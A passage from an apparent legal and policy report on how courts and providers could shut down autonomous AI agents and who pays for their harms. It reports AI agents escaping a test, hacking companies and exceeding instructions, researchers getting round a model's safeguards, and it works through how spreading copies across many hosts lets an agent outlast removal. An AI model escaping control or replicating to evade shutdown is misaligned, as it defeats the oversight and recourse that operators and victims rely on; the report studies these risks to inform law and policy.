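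The removal of PlugX, a type of spying software, had a similar limit. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a version of it from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department said the hackers behind that version worked for the Chinese government. The removal was carried out under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania and took about five months from the first warrant, in August 2024. In October 2025 the security company Arctic Wolf reported that China-linked hackers were again using PlugX, this time to attack European diplomats.

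The Kelihos botnet shows the difference an arrest can make. Security companies disabled it in 2011 and 2012, but its operators soon started new versions. In April 2017, Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, while the American government took over the network, and no comparable revival followed. The government used an injunction like the one against Coreflood, and the Department of Justice added a search warrant "in an abundance of caution".

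People rebuilt Qakbot and the early versions of Kelihos. An agent that could rebuild itself would be a harder problem, because arresting its operator would not stop the agent from renting another server.

### Why Anthropic's models disappeared within hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that both were unavailable within hours.

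The law allowed the order to take effect immediately. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send these letters without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad.

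Anthropic could comply equally quickly because customers used its models over the internet and had no copies of their own. It could cut them off without their cooperation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check anyone's nationality in real time. An order about foreigners therefore shut out Americans too.

It is much less clear whether the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, but restricted everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. It also casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question exports the model, because the user never receives its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged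 the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

Yuen has a strong legal claim, but nobody will sign a transaction for him. The Commerce Department's claim was doubtful, but it was against a company that could comply in an evening and had a lot to lose by refusing.

The government was concerned about a report from Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the change. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode in practice turned a voluntary framework for the most powerful models into licensing. Conner (2026), in *The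 Many Open Questions*, points out that the government hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

The withdrawal would not necessarily have stopped an agent, because its operator could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, or to another company's model. To stop an agent, a court would have to make the provider close the operator's account, and do the same with every other provider the agent could use.

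A provider also has to notice that something is wrong. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company. According to CyberScoop, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading AI companies to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. But OpenAI's models had been online unchecked for four days, according to Lieu's office in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). OpenAI ran those models itself and could presumably have switched them off, so a legal duty to install a switch might not have saved much time.

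### Models that anyone can download

An operator who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without the developer's permission. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall these models after release, and that users can get around their built-in safeguards. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, a letter on 12 June might have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but anyone who had downloaded it in the previous three days could have kept it. American law may also make it hard for the government to act before release. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

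Many people already use Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, their share grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. OpenRouter also accepts cryptocurrency, as Qu and colleagues note, so an agent could pay for these models from its own wallet.

These figures overstate how much is out of reach, because the models on OpenRouter run on somebody's servers. A court could order OpenRouter or the company that owns the servers to refuse a customer. An agent that runs its own copy of a large open-weight model has to rent expensive chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a related argument that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. With a downloaded model, the useful order is one to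 the owner of the computer. That owner may not know what program the customer is running, so the claimant has to identify the right customer first. An agent could avoid renting chips by using a model small enough for an ordinary laptop, but such models are less capable and would probably earn less.

### Scattered computers, unwilling states and innocent customers

Supporters of decentralised computing argue that an agent could spread itself across machines belonging to many unrelated people, so a court would have no single company to give orders to. Each machine would still have an owner, but a court may be unable to reach enough of them at once.

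Suppose an agent keeps copies with five hosts. Each host independently has a 90% chance of removing its copy on any given day, and a single surviving copy can replace the others overnight. The chance that all five copies are removed on the same day is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the agent lasts 1.7 days on average. With 20 hosts, the chance falls to 12% and the average rises to about eight days. If each of the 20 hosts has only a 50% daily chance of removing its copy, the average rises to almost 3,000 years.

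This assumes that the hosts act independently. Authorities can improve their chances by having every host act at the same hour. They can also cut off something that all the copies share, such as a wallet or a model provider. Cost may also limit the number of copies. Allen and colleagues find that the costs of decentralised and centralised AI systems still need to be compared rigorously, and that decentralised infrastructure has no real adoption yet in mainstream AI.

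A stronger objection is that a host in a country that ignores American or English courts can keep the agent as a customer. Other governments sometimes help, as Estonia did when it seized several older Coreflood servers at the United States' request. Where they don't, a court can still order companies within its reach to stop serving the agent, which may then lose its customers, its better models or its USDC. This makes the agent poorer but doesn't necessarily stop it. Gallyamov's case suggests how long a determined group can continue when its members are in a country that won't hand them over.

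The third problem, harm to innocent users, gets worse as orders get faster and broader. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take over domain names belonging to No-IP, a service that some criminals used to control infected computers. The takeover disrupted many of No-IP's law-abiding customers, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. The Fable order affected a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein adds that controls on the model's weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

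A court can avoid most of this harm by naming one account or one rented machine instead of a whole service. The Coreflood order is a good model because it stopped one program, let owners opt out and was temporary. But narrow orders are slower because somebody has to identify the right account. If an agent shares an account with a company's other software, such as payroll, even a narrow order could shut that software down.

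### What would show that an agent can outlast its providers?

The botnets survived because people rebuilt them, and the OpenAI models were online for four days without anyone having ordered them to stop. Neither shows that an agent can keep itself running after its providers obey an order. Convincing evidence would be a case, or a controlled test with the providers' consent, in which:

- every host, model provider and platform that the agent was using cut it off
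- records showed that neither the operator nor anyone else helped it afterwards
- the agent resumed work elsewhere and paid for it with its own money
- it did so again after its new providers cut it off

The second condition would be the hardest to establish, because an operator who secretly restarts an agent leaves almost the same record as an agent that restarts itself. The difference matters because a judge could jail an operator who restarted the agent. Repeating the cut-off matters because an agent might survive the first one with a spare copy it had ready, but be unable to make another.

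## Who answers for what an AI agent does with its assets?

Cutting an agent off from its host or its model can prevent further losses, but someone who has already lost money needs someone to sue. The agent can't be sued under present law because it is not a legal person, so a court has to attribute what it did to a person or company. The victim can then recover money only if that defendant has assets the court can reach.

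### Contracts that nobody read

American contract law dealt with a simple version of this problem long before AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has enacted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces Ohio's version. The federal E-SIGN statute has a similar rule but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

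Courts were already attributing computers' actions to their owners. In 1972 a federal appeals court held State Farm to a lapsed policy that the insurer's computer had reinstated after the customer had an accident. *A Ghost at the Table* (2026), by the law firm Cahill, cites that case but warns that legislators wrote both statutes for predictable software. Cahill knows of no court that has directly applied them to a semi-autonomous AI agent.

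Many websites are not ready for such agents either. Cahill reviewed the terms of service on the main websites for seven leading decentralised finance services, and only one defined "AI agent" and tried to make a person or company responsible for it. Another requires customers to agree that all trades are "solely initiated by you", which may be untrue if an agent picked the trade after its operator asked for a 5% return at moderate risk. An agent that uses the website may accept these terms without keeping a record of them. An agent that sends its transaction straight to the smart contract never encounters the terms, so the website's owner probably has no contract with anybody. Cahill advises operators to assume that they will bear all the consequences of their agents' actions, including actions they never considered.

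UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, has drafted clearer rules for countries to adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2025) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties agreed on another method of attribution. The user cannot avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected. But an optional article stops the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

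Suppose an agent that normally pays five cents for a data file agrees to pay $5,000 for one. The operator could probably get out of the contract under the optional article, because the seller should have realised that something was wrong. If the agent agrees to pay ten cents, the operator is probably bound by the contract.

In 2017, after a fault at the exchange Quoine, its system made customers buy ether from the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Both sides of the trades were automated. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the contracts were valid. The court looked mainly at what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that he had not written the software expecting to profit from someone's mistake. UNCITRAL's optional article also covers what a party should have known, so a court applying it might have reached a different result.

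### An AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Software can't agree to anything, so it doesn't meet this definition. A principal may be bound by an agent who exceeds the principal's instructions, but only if the principal did something that made the agent appear to have authority. Cahill doubts that an operator does this merely by letting software use a wallet address. The rules on sub-agents also fit poorly when an AI agent creates helpers that nobody asked for.

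Under English law, an employer is often liable for an employee's wrongdoing, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability depends on the employee being liable. In August 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on liability for AI harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce concluded an AI system's acts can't create vicarious liability, because the system has no legal personality and so can't be liable itself. An employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who used the system negligently.

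Companies have had little success blaming their software. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. Blycha and colleagues also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. In that claim, the legal agent is the software company, which can be sued.

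The same act can also lead to claims against different people. Perplexity's Comet browser used customers' Amazon accounts, with their permission, to shop for them. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed in its claim against Perplexity for unauthorised access, because Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. As of June, the injunction against Perplexity was on hold and an appeal was pending. If Comet had bought the wrong item, Amazon would presumably have charged the customer, but its access claim was against Perplexity, the developer.

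### Negligence and defective products

Someone who had no contract with the operator will usually have to show that a person was careless or a product was defective. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Jurisdiction Taskforce considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce's statement is not binding, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier work on crypto assets.

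Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so an operator cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent did. After so many published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, an operator should expect that an agent with a wallet might pay the wrong person, even if nobody could have guessed that a stranger would persuade Freysa that sending money meant receiving it.

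Official guidance may help a court decide what a careful operator would have done. The first version of the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for them. It lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a person's approval may be appropriate. It also suggests requiring approval only above a certain amount, which would avoid defeating the agent's purpose by making a person approve every 26-cent payment. An operator who let an agent send $100,000 without any check would have trouble showing that this was reasonable.

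A claim can fail because of the type of loss, even when the operator was careless. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, such as damage from a fire in an AI-controlled heater, but not for purely financial loss, such as money an agent spent on a worthless token.

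A developer may also reduce its liability for negligence by giving up control of its system. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers could therefore be liable for failing to close a criminal's account. A company that published the model's weights might avoid liability because it can't cut off the criminal's access, though a court might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

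### Who could pay and who could stop it?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an easy case for assigning responsibility, because one company built the models, ran them and has money. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the roughly two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its safety practices. OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

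The state wants each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued to pay $2,500 per violation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A judge could count the violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

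An agent's actions are much harder to attribute to anyone when different people supply its parts. For example, an agent with an anonymous operator might sell market data it doesn't have, collect $300,000, and keep the money as bitcoin under a sealed key. The agent might use an open-weight model on protected hardware that it rents through a decentralised computing network, and it might have raised its first funds by selling a token.

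| | Possible basis for liability | Could they pay $300,000? | Could they stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Releasing a model with inadequate safeguards | Usually | No, because the agent has its own copy of the model |
| Hardware maker | A defect in the hardware, if there was one | Yes | Probably not |
| Owner of the rented machine | Continuing to host the agent after a warning | Perhaps not | Yes, until it moves to another machine |
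| Operator | Setting up the agent and its task | Unknown | Only if they kept a way to instruct it or switch it off |
| Token holders | Partnership, if they run the project together | Some of them | Only if their votes control the software |

The hardware maker has the most money and the weakest connection to the fraud, since its product worked as intended. The machine's owner can stop the agent but may earn only a few dollars a day from it. The sealed hardware also makes it harder to prove that any of these suppliers knew about the fraud. Hu and Fangting describe a scenario by Joshua Krook in which an agent hires people to carry out separate parts of a crime, and none of them knows enough to be guilty.

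English law can sometimes help a claimant when several people contribute to one loss. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not succeed against someone whose carelessness materially contributed to the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. But each defendant must still have broken a duty to the claimant, and the combined effect of several blameless suppliers doesn't make any of them liable.

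A court can order the machine's owner to stop hosting the agent without finding the owner at fault, and it can decide separately who must pay damages. The victim might therefore get an injunction against the owner quickly but spend years looking for the operator.

### Making the agent a legal person

Some scholars would fill this gap by letting victims sue the agent. Qu and colleagues consider giving a self-sustaining agent limited legal personality for practical reasons, without humanlike rights. A court could then fine the agent or order it to do something, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Victims could still sue the agent after its operator had died or disappeared.

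Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, go further in their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider future AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If neither side can rely on the other's promises, each may have a reason to attack first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let both sides gain from repeated trade, so an AI system would have something to lose by cheating or attacking.

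This could give an agent a reason to pay a judgment without anyone forcing it to. If an agent earns $200 a week and refusing to pay $5,000 would shut it out of business for a year, paying is the better choice. But if it can open a new wallet under a new name the same afternoon, it loses almost nothing by refusing. The argument works only if the agent responds to such incentives and can't easily replace its identity.

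Shawn Bayern, another law professor, argued in 2014 that American company law might already give software most of what legal personality would. Under his proposal, a person forms a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member. Its operating agreement commits it to do whatever a program decides. The founder gives the company some money and then resigns, leaving it with no members but still able to own property and make contracts. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks the agreement can override this rule in some states. Other lawyers disagree, and no court appears to have tested the idea.

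In his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's method could work but considered it dangerous. A company controlled only by software has nobody to imprison, so he expected such companies to do best in crime, where human competitors have to worry about punishment. Incorporation would also conceal the software behind an ordinary company name. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop such companies, because American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a more permissive state or country.

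At least three US states have rejected AI personhood. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited government bodies from recognising AI personhood in 2024. Ohio legislators introduced a bill in 2025 that would also prevent AI systems from owning property. The three state laws may not block Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the company, which states already recognise.

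### A defendant whose money nobody can take

Legal personality would not have done much to help anyone recover money from the original Spore.fun agent, which had $114,072 in its wallet. A customer could have sued the agent as a legal person and won, but the court would have had no way to take the assets if nobody could instruct the program or read its sealed key. Freezing any USDC in the wallet would not have required treating the agent as a person.

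Suing a thing can work if someone can take hold of it. Admiralty courts have long let people sue a ship when they can't find or reach its owner, because an officer can detain the ship in port. The owner then usually offers a guarantee to get the ship released, and the claimant can collect on that guarantee. A court could treat an agent's USDC in much the same way, but not bitcoin held under a sealed key.

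Legal personality could also make victims worse off. Suppose an operator has $1 million in reachable assets and gives an agent $50,000, and the agent causes a $500,000 loss for which the operator would be liable. The victim could collect the full amount from the operator. If the law treated the agent as a separate person and protected the operator as it protects a company's shareholders, the victim could collect at most $50,000, and possibly nothing if the agent held bitcoin.

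Qu and colleagues recognise this danger. Besides the power to freeze or seize the agent's funds, they would keep liable anyone who materially helped deploy the agent or profited from it, especially anyone who left out required safeguards. These additions make their proposal much safer, but the victim's protection then comes from the seizable funds and the liable people. The agent's legal status mainly simplifies the paperwork after an operator disappears.

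### Putting money within reach beforehand

An operator with few assets also has less reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a co-signer costs $20,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 million loss from 10% to 5%. This prevents $50,000 of losses a year on average, so it is worth buying. But if a court could take only $100,000 from the operator, the co-signer saves the operator just $5,000 a year. In general, the operator gains from a precaution only if

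(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × min(*L*, *A*) > *c*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a loss without and with the precaution, *L* is the loss, *A* is what a court can take from the operator, and *c* is the precaution's cost. Here *A* would have to exceed $400,000. A law that made this operator deposit another $350,000 with a court or a bank would therefore make the co-signer worth buying. It would also mean that at least $350,000 was available to victims if the operator vanished.

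A deposit ties up money even if nothing goes wrong. At 5% interest, a $350,000 deposit costs $17,500 a year. That would be far too much for a typical x402 buyer, who spent about $38 in a month. Legislators could set the deposit according to the agent's spending cap, but an agent that commits fraud or breaks into a computer can cause losses far larger than that cap.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper for the crypto project NetX, Ruan (2026) proposes a similar sanction, under which an agent that misbehaves would forfeit a stake. This would pay a victim only if the forfeited money went to them. If the stake were in the project's own token, a scandal might also reduce its value just when it was needed.

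Compulsory insurance could cover the full $1 million without tying up that much money. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $100,000 a year without the co-signer and $50,000 with it, so the operator would save money by paying $20,000 for the co-signer. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the operator would have less reason to be careful than without insurance. Insurers need data on past losses to set the right price, but very little exists for agents with wallets. Some insurers are starting to avoid the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from business liability policies.

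Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue the manufacturer or anyone else responsible, so the victim does not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed. A similar rule for AI agents would leave claims against developers and suppliers to the insurer. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies might stop using agents if legislators imposed strict liability without a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

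Registration can identify who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't provide money to compensate victims. IMDA suggests that each agent have its own identity, tied where necessary to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The registry in Blycha and colleagues' legal architecture would also link agents to responsible people. If the registry also required proof of insurance, a seller could check an agent's coverage before dealing with it, and a victim would know whom to ask for payment. This requirement would also make it more expensive for an agent to abandon a debt by changing its identity.

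An insurer might charge less if a co-signer could stop payments from an agent's wallet, and refuse to cover a wallet with a sealed key that nobody could override. Operators who wanted such a key would then have to break the law by going uninsured or move somewhere that doesn't require insurance. Their victims would still need compensation. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced motorists. If a similar fund paid out $5 million a year for losses caused by uninsured agents, and 1,000 insured operators shared the cost equally, each would pay $5,000 a year for agents that others had launched and abandoned.
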